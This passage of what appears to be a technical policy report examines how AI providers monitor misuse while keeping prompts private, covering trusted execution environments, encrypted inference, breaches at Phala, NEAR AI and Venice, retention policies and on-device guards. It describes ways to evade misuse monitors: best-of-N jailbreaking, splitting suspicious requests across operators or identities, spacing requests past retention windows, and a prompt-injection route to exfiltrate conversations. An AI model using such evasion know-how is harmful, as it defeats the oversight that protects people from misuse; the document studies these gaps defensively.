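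| Anthropic's confidential inference paper | Research from 2025 | No monitoring plan in Anthropic's summary | No product to check |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | In testing since November 25, 2026 | None reported inside it; automated review in a companion product | OpenAI promises verifiable controls |

Apple hides the sender as well as the text. Requests pass through relays run by Cloudflare or Fastly, so Apple doesn't learn who sent them unless the relay company colludes with it. When a device obtains permission to use the service, Apple attaches eight bits of fraud information. Apple doesn't disclose what they mean, and only the TEE processes them. A guard model could refuse requests in such a system, but banning the person who sent them would be hard, because the system is designed to hide the sender's identity.

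Meta gives the clearest description of a content check. A model in a separate trusted execution environment (TEE) tests whether summaries of WhatsApp messages comply with Meta's standards. The check applies to the summaries themselves, and summarizing is a narrow task. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026) that TEEs do not reconcile AI features with the privacy people expect from encrypted messaging.

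*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, describes the security and privacy assurances of Google's system as difficult to verify. If Google does run a guard inside that system, outsiders can't confirm it by the method above without the source code.

Anthropic's paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, covers protecting both model weights and customers' data. The same hardware can protect both, and a thief who copied the encrypted weights could not use them without the key. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to build a key-release system that could also keep safety checks in place.

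The newest product is OpenAI's Private Inference, which isolates customers' data while the model runs. Sam Altman announced on November 25 that a small group of customers had begun testing it, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article mentions no monitoring inside Private Inference. The companion product includes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents as a way to check for risks across several interactions.

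In 2025, while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said it would build automated systems to detect safety problems and might pass only serious cases to a small team of human reviewers. Under that plan, a private system would need a way to release text to the reviewers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that TEEs can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

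Updates are a problem because each one changes the fingerprint. If clients accept any new version the provider signs, the provider can remove the guard or add a route for text to leave. If every version needs an outside review first, an urgent fix may have to wait while attackers exploit the flaw.

Another approach is to send the evidence to the customer. The same Chinese report describes an Anthropic arrangement for businesses, abbreviated EFS, that stores data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't read them. This could help a bank catch an employee misusing the model, but it does little if the customer itself is misusing it.

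Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers TEEs with its Model Vault service and plans to publish all the software that serves the model. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that auditors could then confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. An overseer would also want to ask those auditors whether the software checks requests at all.

### The failures of November 2026

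In November 2026, private inference companies had to explain two break-ins and a serious design flaw. The published accounts don't attribute any of them to a broken chip.

Phala runs models only in TEEs. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) and reports from other outlets covered a study that had planted fake secrets in prompts. Miller later identified Phala as apparently one of the three companies that the reseller OpenRouter had dropped. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three, but it links to Phala's preliminary incident report. OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints from its "zero data retention" category, some only as a precaution.

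According to Miller, who cites Phala's incident report, the attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE did not protect the prompts either. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported production traffic passing through software left in this mode.

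Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a June 1 attack on the systems around the company's TEEs. The attacker used a bug in a management interface to change protected machines that belonged to other customers. Phala reversed the changes. A client that checks a machine's certificate before every session may notice that its code has changed, but a client that checked only at sign-up would not.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a failure that began inside the protected program. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran NEAR AI's models, that let them run code on one inference server. On November 8 the attacker could have watched requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also took account details of about 100 users from another internal system and data from 18 AI agents running outside any TEE.

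Customers would not have learned of the flaw from the certificate, because the vulnerable software was part of the code it identified. The attacker added malicious instructions while the program was running, after the hardware had fingerprinted it. An attacker in that position could presumably have switched off a guard model too, and new certificates might still have listed that model.

Volunteer auditors nearly caught the problem. Miller reports that SGLang had an administrative route for updating the weights, and that NEAR AI had not set a password for it. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, flagged the missing password in August and pointed out in September that only NEAR AI's own proxy kept outsiders away. It missed two flaws that the attacker needed. One of the administrative routes could run code, and a bug in the proxy let an outside request through. NEAR AI apparently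 left the password unset after these warnings, so publishing the code and having people read it was not enough to secure the system.

Venice resells private inference from other companies. A security researcher known as KTibow reported that Venice's encryption did not cover the key that the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. Venice's server rewrites this key on every request, so an employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answer. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation.

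Miller gives no evidence that anyone exploited the Venice flaw. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including one by Miller. The weakness was in how the gateway delivered the key, so the model could have been running in a sound TEE the whole time.

Three cases are too few to give a failure rate for TEEs, though Miller notes that the companies relying on them handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the providers it dropped. The lack of auditing is more worrying. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software, which covered a component called dstack in 2025, and of no program at these companies that pays outsiders to find flaws in it.

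### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the host's hardware with the text. The client encrypts the prompt with its own key, and the host calculates with the encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. For two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(a)\oplus\mathrm{Enc}(b)\big)\approx a+b,\qquad \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(a)\otimes\mathrm{Enc}(b)\big)\approx ab,$$

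where $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ are operations on the encrypted values. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and the host approximates the remaining steps with them. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further ones, so the host has to run an expensive refreshing step, known as bootstrapping, again and again.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a prompt of 128 private tokens through Llama-3-8B this way in 94.5 seconds on one H100, a data-center graphics card, and in 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times cover only reading the prompt, not generating an answer.

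Generating text under encryption is much slower. Most systems need the client to decrypt each new token and send it back before the next pass. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) kept the whole process on the server, so the client could go offline until the answer was ready. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on an H100, and each generated token took 544 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours.

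An encrypted guard model is more realistic because it has to process the text only once. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a small model used for classification, under encryption in 15 seconds on one H100. At that speed, checking a million requests would take the card about 174 days. A bank might accept that speed for a few sensitive requests, but a chat service would not.

The host computes the guard's verdict in encrypted form, and only the key holder can decrypt it. In the usual design, the key holder is the user, who could ignore a verdict of "forbidden" or report a different one.

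The host could still act on a verdict it can't read. Suppose the guard's encrypted verdict $v$ is 0 for an allowed request and 1 for a forbidden one, and $y$ is the encrypted answer. The host picks large random numbers $R$ and returns

$$y'=y+vR.$$

An allowed answer arrives intact, while the random numbers make a forbidden one unreadable. In practice the guard would have to bring $v$ very close to 0 or 1, since even a small error multiplied by $R$ could spoil a legitimate answer. This would enforce the policy, but the host would not learn who had tried to get forbidden answers or what they had asked for, so it would have no grounds for suspending anyone.

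Secure multiparty computation spreads the trust over several servers instead. The client splits each number into random-looking shares. For example, it could split 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. Neither share reveals anything alone. The servers can add numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs a great many multiplications.

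This method can give an overseer the verdict without the text, because at the end the servers send the overseer only their shares of the verdict. The protection fails if the servers pool their shares of the prompt, so independent organizations have to run them. If one company owned both servers, the method would protect the user only from outsiders.

The time and data required again depend on the amount of text. PUMA, an earlier system that *FESC* (2026) cites, needed about five minutes for one token with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. A newer design, *CipherGenome* (2026), has the client take part at every layer and processes 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s, but with a model of genetic sequences, not text. It exchanges 8.94 MB per token, or about 9.2 GB for the 1,024 tokens, which would take 12 minutes to send over a 100 Mbit/s line. A user who takes part at every layer might also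 be able to falsify a guard's result.

| Method | Who can read the text | Who can read the guard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | The program inside | Anyone to whom the program sends it |
| Homomorphic encryption, user's key | The user | The user |
| Homomorphic encryption, key split between user and overseer | Both together | Whoever receives it after both help to decrypt it |
| Multiparty computation | The user, or the servers if they collude | Whoever receives the servers' shares of it |

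If the key is split, a user who expects a bad verdict can refuse to help decrypt it. The host would therefore have to withhold the answer until the overseer had seen the verdict.

For now, a TEE is the only one of these methods fast enough to run a guard on ordinary chat traffic.

### Checking a claim of monitored private inference

A provider that claims to keep prompts private and still monitor them should be able to answer these questions with evidence:

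1. Which components handle readable text or keys, and does the certificate cover all of them? Include the gateway, since Venice's flaw was there.
2. Can an outsider build the published source code and get the same fingerprint?
3. Does the client reject old certificates and machines in a developer mode? Try connecting to one, because Phala's breached server was in such a mode.
4. Does the fingerprint include the guard's weights, policy and alert threshold? If it covers only a call to an outside guard, ask who runs that guard and who can read what it receives.
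5. Can any request reach the model without passing the guard? Check the administrative routes as well as the public ones, and send test requests that the guard should refuse through every gateway.
6. How many harmful requests does the guard miss, and how many harmless ones does it flag, on traffic like this service's?
7. Who receives an alert, and does it identify an account? If only the customer receives it, treat the customer's own misuse as unmonitored.
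8. Under what conditions can flagged text leave the TEE, who reads it, and does the program publish a signed count?
9. Who reviews updates before clients accept the new fingerprint, and who can approve an urgent fix?
10. Who last audited the version now running, and what did the provider do about the findings? Ask to see the open ones, since teemoon had flagged NEAR AI's missing password about three months before the attack.
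11. Can the same provider, or another one, serve the same model without the guard? If so, count a refusal as a delay until there is evidence that users don't switch.

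## Detecting misuse spread over sessions, accounts and operators

A guard model that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can miss an attack made up of requests that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question. The two questions together suggest a planned break-in, although the company's own security tester would also ask both.

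Anthropic gives more examples in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tried 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter without memory might block 299 and let the last one through, and nobody could tell afterwards that the requests were connected. According to Anthropic, state espionage and data extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

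Theft of a customer's access key is hard to spot for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so only a change in behavior over time reveals the theft. OpenAI adds groups of accounts that work together, threats disguised as routine research, and AI agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop. The agent's user may intend no harm, but a monitor still has to connect the instruction to stop with what the agent did later.

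### Twelve requests and four operators

Suppose four operators run the same model, and each raises an alert when one customer sends five suspicious requests within 30 days. An attacker sends twelve such requests in that time, none bad enough to refuse on its own, and splits them equally among the operators. Each operator counts only three, so none raises an alert. If the operators pooled their records, they would count twelve, which is enough to trigger one.

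In general, if the threshold is $m$ and the attacker uses $J$ operators, the number of suspicious requests that raise no alert is

$$(m-1)J.$$

That makes 16 requests a month with four operators, compared with four requests if the operators pool their records. A split system can divide the requests even if the attacker doesn't plan it. A gateway that picks the cheapest host for each request scatters every customer's history, and so does a Petals client that moves between servers.

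Even after pooling their records, the operators need some way to tell that the twelve requests came from one person. If the attacker registered with four email addresses, the pooled records would show four customers with three requests each.

The attacker can also space the requests out. At one every eight days, the twelve requests take 88 days, and no 30-day period contains more than four. Keeping records for longer would catch this, but it would also mean keeping everyone else's conversations for longer.

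The third complication is that pooling also adds up false alarms. Suppose the check wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as suspicious, and an honest business sends 1,000 requests a month to each of four operators. Each operator would see one false mark on average, with about a 0.4% chance of seeing five or more. The pooled record would contain four on average, with a 37% chance of five or more. Raising the pooled threshold from five to eleven would lower the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3% and still catch the attacker's twelve requests, but it would miss an attacker who sent ten.

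### From the 30-day rule to logs that customers keep

Until June 2026, eligible business customers could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models on June 9, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It began keeping all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public.

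The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read businesses' retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations in certain cases, such as when automated systems flagged them, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required it to be kept. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

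Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why many businesses found the rule hard to accept. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Regulated companies also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so they wanted any reviewer to be one of their own staff. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the questions.

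In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests while still offering ZDR. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was preparing to soften its own rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents the announcement as a response to the objections.

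OpenAI had planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its documentation now refers customers to a white paper and a setup guide, and describes three arrangements:

- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The customer sets up storage that it controls, and OpenAI's automated monitoring works with that.
- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.** OpenAI gives a customer written notice that a model no longer qualifies for ZDR. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reads them unless the law requires it.
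- **Safety Retention.** If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

In August, OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to continue offering ZDR, but under Private Retention it can withdraw ZDR from a customer without citing a severe risk. The record kept under Private Retention may also be incomplete. For at least some services, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If none of the twelve requests in the example were flagged and OpenAI sampled one request in ten, the record would contain about one of the twelve.

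Anthropic's rollout of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is harder to follow. *Covered Models*, which the company has updated since releasing Fable 5.2 on November 9, still says the safeguards "will roll out in phases". The sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that the phased rollout is under way but that applying does not guarantee access.

In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models under ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers still check this traffic and that it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But for now it has given up the 30-day record for these customers, which it called essential in August. Anyone relying on Anthropic's pattern detection needs to know which customers it currently covers.

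### How the two designs differ

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers who buy there | In the customer's storage or OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer manages its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
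| Whose software reads it | Anthropic's | OpenAI's | Anthropic's |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer |
| What the developer learns | Flagged text, through approved reviewers | The category and severity | Not specified |
| Who can suspend access | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, but it describes no procedure for acting on these alerts |

In both newer designs, the developer's software still reads the text. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", because software must decrypt a record to scan it. A customer who holds the keys can cut off the software's access later, but the software can read the text while processing it. OpenAI's Private Inference could narrow the gap between these two promises, but OpenAI has given no date for general availability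 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

The software also has to keep some information between requests, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He considers the approach feasible but hard to verify. OpenAI says that its systems discard the data after analysis and keep only narrow signals about any abuse they detect. The full text presumably stays in the customer's storage, where the software can read it again.

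How long customers keep the data affects what Anthropic's software can find. Anthropic says only that the software examines a "rolling window" of traffic. Help Net Security notes that unless the window's length is known, nobody can work out what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. Reports conflict on how long customers must keep the data. The DeepLearning.AI article says the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If customers can choose, one that keeps 90 days of data could catch an attacker who sends one request every eight days, but one that keeps only two days of data would catch very little.

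Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets a customer separately turn on storage in its own account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review. A customer that turns on only the storage would presumably still be subject to human review by Anthropic. Where logs are stored may also matter in court. In 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said that zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it never had their data. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs held on a customer's servers.

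### Stolen keys, insiders and dishonest customers

Both designs should work best against stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and wants the misuse to stop. If an employee's key is sending requests at three in the morning, a bank can check whether the employee is sending them and cancel the key if not. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI also receives the category and severity of the alert, so it could suspend access if nobody at the bank responded. Anthropic describes alerts that go to the customer, so a thief could continue until someone at the bank read them.

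The twelve-request problem can also occur within a single provider, if a thief has API keys from four customers and sends three requests through each. Each customer's record is in its own account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic says that detection requires linking data across accounts, but neither company's announcement explains whether the software compares different customers' records. Without that comparison, three suspicious requests per customer may never raise an alert, but making it requires moving some information out of each customer's storage, and customers will want to know what information.

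A dishonest insider is a harder case. Suppose a bank employee uses the model to plan a theft from the bank. The bank's security team would want the alert and could compare it with door records and emails that no AI company has. This works only if the alert reaches someone other than the insider. An insider who manages the storage could delete the relevant records, and one who manages the keys could lock out the monitoring software. The bank should therefore not let the people who review alerts also manage the storage or the keys.

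The developer could guard against deletion without keeping any text. For each record its software writes, it could store a hash of the record combined with a random number. If a record went missing or changed, the stored hash would have no match. The developer could also refuse to serve a customer whose storage it could no longer read. OpenAI and Anthropic mention neither measure in their announcements, although customers control the storage in both designs.

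When the customer is the misuser, sending it the alerts may do more harm than good. Each alert shows which patterns the software can detect, and the customer can change its behavior until the alerts stop. Someone could set up a company to get access to a powerful model and use the alerts this way. Both companies check customers' eligibility first, which makes this harder but does not help with an established business that turns to fraud.

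OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer. But it has to decide from a category and a severity, without reading the text. At the error rates in the earlier examples, where about 8% of alerts were real, suspending customers on one signal would mostly punish innocent ones. Customers can appeal by sharing the relevant text. A fraudster would probably refuse, but a law firm with a duty of confidentiality might too, so OpenAI could not treat a refusal as an admission.

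OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse even under zero data retention (ZDR), and a person reviews them because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases. A dishonest customer therefore cannot hide a flagged image by refusing to share it.

### When a customer ignores its alerts

Even an honest customer may fail to act on alerts. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as Help Net Security puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a team for this. A company of 50 people may have one person who handles security one day a week, and if most alerts are false, that person will soon stop reading them carefully. The customer also has a reason to keep the record short, because it pays its cloud company to store the record and pays again each time the software reads it.

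Anthropic says that people who review alerts add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, and that after an alert the customer's "people take it from there". In its announcement, Anthropic sets no deadline for a response and doesn't say whether it learns that an alert went unanswered. One customer it quotes praises having control over what happens after a detection, but that control is a difficulty for a regulator.

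Anthropic still has other means of enforcement. It controls access to the model, and the classifiers that check each request work separately from the pattern alerts. Those classifiers would catch a customer who asked outright for a weapon, but they help less against requests that look harmless individually, which is why Anthropic wanted a record.

OpenAI's design leaves less to the customer, since OpenAI receives a signal even if the customer does nothing, but the customer still has to investigate. Comparing this plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule in CBINEWS, Gogia says that the provider holds the alert while the customer holds the case, and that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A week later, Anthropic announced a design in which the customer could hold both the alert and the case.

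As a compromise, the software could alert only the customer at first, then send the developer the alert's category and severity if the customer did not close it within, say, three days. Severe alerts could go to both at once. An honest customer would keep its privacy in most cases, though it would lose some if it ignored its alerts. A dishonest customer could still close every alert as a false alarm, so the developer would also need to count alerts closed this way and ask for evidence when the same customer had closed 50 in a month.

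Outsiders can't yet judge how well either design works. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had disclosed the criteria its software uses to label something unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how much misuse its system catches. The customers quoted in it helped design the system, and they mostly praise the way it handles custody of the data.

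### Linking events between companies

Both designs work within one developer's service, but the four operators in the example are separate companies, and so are the hosts behind a gateway. They could share reports of known threats, use common account identifiers, or compare their lists with a method that reveals only the overlaps.

Companies already share threat information. OpenAI's privacy policy says it receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" to prevent fraud and abuse, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says it responds to notices from outside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies can use such reports to pass on an attacker's network addresses, payment details and methods. But someone must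 first detect the attacker, and in the twelve-request example no operator sees enough to start an investigation.

Shared lists work automatically, but only for material that recurs. OpenAI's methods include hash-matching and blocklists. Child protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation compile hashes of known abuse images, so a company can recognize a copy of an image that someone else found. Prompts rarely repeat exactly. Changing one letter of a prompt changes an ordinary hash completely, and best-of-N jailbreaking consists of such changes. Operators could compare prompts by meaning instead, but they would have to exchange numbers that might reveal the text, much as activations do.

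Operators could add up weak warnings about the same person if they used common account identifiers. Child protection has a version of this in Lantern, a program the Tech Coalition started in 2023. Member companies share signals such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their rules, which can prompt another company to look at the same person's account. These signals concern accounts that a member has already caught, so a similar program for AI misuse would not by itself combine weak warnings from several operators.

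AI companies often have less to share, because the business that sold the access keeps the user's identity. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, says in Anthropic's announcement that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "customer data and identities never leave our side". That protects its customers, but Anthropic could not tell whether the same person was using both Cognition and another such product. Some businesses pass scrambled user IDs to Anthropic, but these don't solve the problem if each business scrambles them differently. If all of them used the same method, the same person's IDs would match, but anyone who knew the method could scramble a list of likely email addresses and use the matches to identify users.

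Private matching, or private set intersection, avoids this by having each company add its own secret. Suppose operators A and B each have a list of email addresses linked to suspicious requests:

1. Each converts every address $x$ into a large number $H(x)$ with the same public hash.
2. A raises its numbers to a secret power $a$ and sends them to B. B raises its own to a secret power $b$ and sends them to A.
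3. Each raises the numbers it received to its own secret power, and B sends its results back to A.
4. A looks for numbers that appear in both sets of results.

An address on both lists gives the same final number, because

$$\big(H(x)^a\big)^b=\big(H(x)^b\big)^a.$$

All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to work out the secret powers. A learns which of its addresses are also on B's list and how long that list is, but not B's other addresses. The technique is in everyday use elsewhere, and Google uses a related method to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the ones they type. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention this technique in their descriptions of their monitoring, and its use for linking AI misuse between operators is still only a proposal.

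The operators would also have to add up their counts to detect the twelve requests. They could do this with multiparty computation, in which each operator would split its count of three into random-looking pieces called secret shares. The group would reveal only whether the total had passed the threshold. No operator would learn how many requests the others had seen, or anything about customers whose totals stayed below the threshold.

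A dishonest operator could use the matching to find out whether journalists or competitors' customers appear on another operator's list, by adding their addresses to its own. Limiting the length of each list would slow this down. An overlap can also be misleading because operators' errors are related, since a security researcher's work looks suspicious to every operator's classifier. If the errors were unrelated and each of four operators wrongly listed 1% of its customers, an innocent customer of all four would be on every list only once in 100 million cases. A match should therefore start an investigation, which the operator with the readable text is best placed to carry out.

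Private matching also needs an identifier that is hard to replace. An attacker can open four email accounts in a few minutes, but getting four payment cards in different names takes more effort. In an open network such as public Petals, a client may have no account at all, and its network address can change from day to day. Requiring an invitation or a deposit makes new identities harder to obtain, and the network's operators could then match clients by their invitations or deposits.

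## Controlling models that run on the user's own device

Operators have no records to pool when a model runs on a user's own phone or laptop. The remaining controls depend on how the model got onto the device.

| | Part of the operating system | Shipped in an app | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Apple's and Google's small language models | Image generation in Microsoft Paint | Llama or Qwen on a home PC |
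| Who chooses the model | The system's maker | The app's maker | The user |
| Who runs the guard model | The system's maker | The app's maker, sometimes on a server | The user, if anyone |
| How a fix arrives | With a system update | With an app update | The user downloads it, or doesn't |

Anyone with a decent laptop can also download open weights and bypass the other controls, so controls in operating systems and apps mostly affect people who aren't trying hard to avoid them. That is still most people, including children, careless users and anyone who would give up after one refusal.

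### Models inside the operating system

Apple's third generation of models includes two that run on the device. Apple gives their sizes as 3 billion and 20 billion weights, though the larger one uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Other companies' apps reach the on-device model through Apple's Foundation Models framework, which comes with a guard. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a request goes through these steps:

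1. The app combines its developer's standing instructions with whatever the user typed.
2. The guard checks all of this, along with any tool calls, and blocks harmful input.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. The guard checks the answer too, in case a cleverly worded prompt got past the first check.
5. If the guard blocks anything, the app receives an error and has to explain it to the user.

Apple tells developers to treat the guard as the bottom layer and add their own safety measures on top. Apple trained the model to favor the developer's instructions over the user's prompt, so safety rules belong in the instructions, though Apple concedes that this is "not bulletproof". An app can also offer a fixed list of prompts instead of an empty text box. That probably does more for safety than any wording of the instructions, because users who can only choose from a list have little room to request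 something harmful, such as malware.

Part of the protection with Apple's 3-billion-parameter on-device model came from its limited ability. In 2025 Apple advised developers not to use it for code, arithmetic or facts. This protection shrinks as each new generation becomes more capable, so an overseer should retest the model whenever it changes.

Google's arrangement is similar. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, apps use the on-device model of that name through AICore, a part of Android that has safety filters. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbids developers from extracting the weights and applies Google's general policy on prohibited uses.

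Android also limits how much an app can use the model. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, each app has a quota and can run the model only while the app is in the foreground. One error message mentions battery use, so Google may not have designed these limits to prevent misuse. They would still hinder an app that tried to write spam overnight, and they would slow down best-of-N jailbreaking.

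A central provider can have a person review a doubtful refusal, but nobody is monitoring refusals when the model runs on a user's device. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a post on Apple's developer forum, an app developer reports that the guardrail blocked "Judd Trump", the name of a professional snooker player. Apple offers a more permissive setting, but the developer understood that it applies only to free text, not to the structured output the app needed. The remedy is to report the error to Apple and wait for an update.

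Misuse that the safeguards miss is harder to find than a mistaken refusal, because a user who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it. Apple can't count such cases unless the device sends it data, which would weaken the privacy Apple advertises.

Contracts provide some of the missing control. Apple's developer agreement bars developers from knowingly prompting its models for harmful content, and it lets Apple withdraw access to its services without notice, including by revoking an app's entitlements (the permissions Apple grants it). Apple's user terms let it suspend access to its AI features and judge whether use is unreasonable from its volume, frequency and pattern. Apple can measure these on its servers, but the terms don't explain how it would do so for requests that never leave the phone.

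### Models shipped in an app

One way for an app maker to supply its own model on an Apple device is through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tunes Apple's model. Apple (2025) defines an adapter as serving a purpose that its acceptable use requirements permit. The contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and to keep their adapters compatible with the current model. If they don't, the app may stop working with the current operating system. This lets Apple retire old combinations of model and adapter even if the developer wants to keep them.

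Fine-tuning a model on transcripts for a permitted purpose, such as customer service, could still unintentionally weaken its refusals, so the developer needs to repeat the safety tests with the adapter loaded.

Developers can instead put a complete model in the app. Apple's guard is part of the framework, so it doesn't cover a model that doesn't use the framework, and the developer has to supply one. Apple's remaining control is over distribution. Under this agreement, developers must get Apple's approval to distribute iPhone apps through the App Store or use one of Apple's other channels, but they can distribute Mac apps outside the store with an Apple certificate.

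The agreement also forbids most apps from downloading executable code. Model weights are data, not code in the usual sense, so this rule may not stop an app from downloading a different model after Apple's review. Whoever approves such an app for a workplace should ask where it gets its weights and whether it checks a signature on them.

The developer signs a hash of the model file, and the app checks the signed hash before loading the file. This catches tampering on the way to the device but offers little protection against the device's owner, who may be able to change the software that does the checking.

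Permissions are more reliable because they don't depend on the model behaving well. On an iPhone, an app can normally read and write data only in its own storage area. If a model in that app is tricked into trying to open another app's files, it still can't open them. On an ordinary PC, a model connected to tools may be able to access everything the PC's owner can.

### Safety checks on a server, generation on the device

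Microsoft's image generators in Paint and Photos run locally on PCs with a suitable AI chip, but the user has to be online and signed in to a Microsoft account. Content filtering runs in Microsoft's cloud, which receives the prompt along with device and user identifiers. Microsoft calls this a "hybrid approach" in its instructions for Paint, and says it doesn't store the pictures.

The rules for Photos resemble those for an ordinary hosted service. Microsoft monitors prompts for abuse, blocks requests that could produce harmful images and may automatically suspend users who keep trying. It collects the prompts and data on how the app and the models responded. It has paused the AI features of Photos in South Korea while it adapts the service to local requirements. Such a pause would be hard to impose on a model that needed no connection.

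Microsoft can still monitor use, enforce its rules and identify users, which providers usually can't do when a model runs locally. Users give up much of the privacy they might expect from a model on their own machine, and they can't use the model offline.

In August 2026 a software engineer, Xusheng Li, published an analysis of these apps that went further than Microsoft's documentation. Li examined the program files and, as CyberInsider reports, reproduced the requests that Paint makes to the moderation service. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* (2026) summarizes the process in five steps:

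1. The app sends the prompt and settings to Microsoft.
2. If the prompt passes, the server returns a possibly modified version of it and two unique identifiers.
3. The PC generates the image.
4. The app hides one of the identifiers in the pixels.
5. When the user saves the image, the app uploads it to obtain a signed label stating that AI made it.

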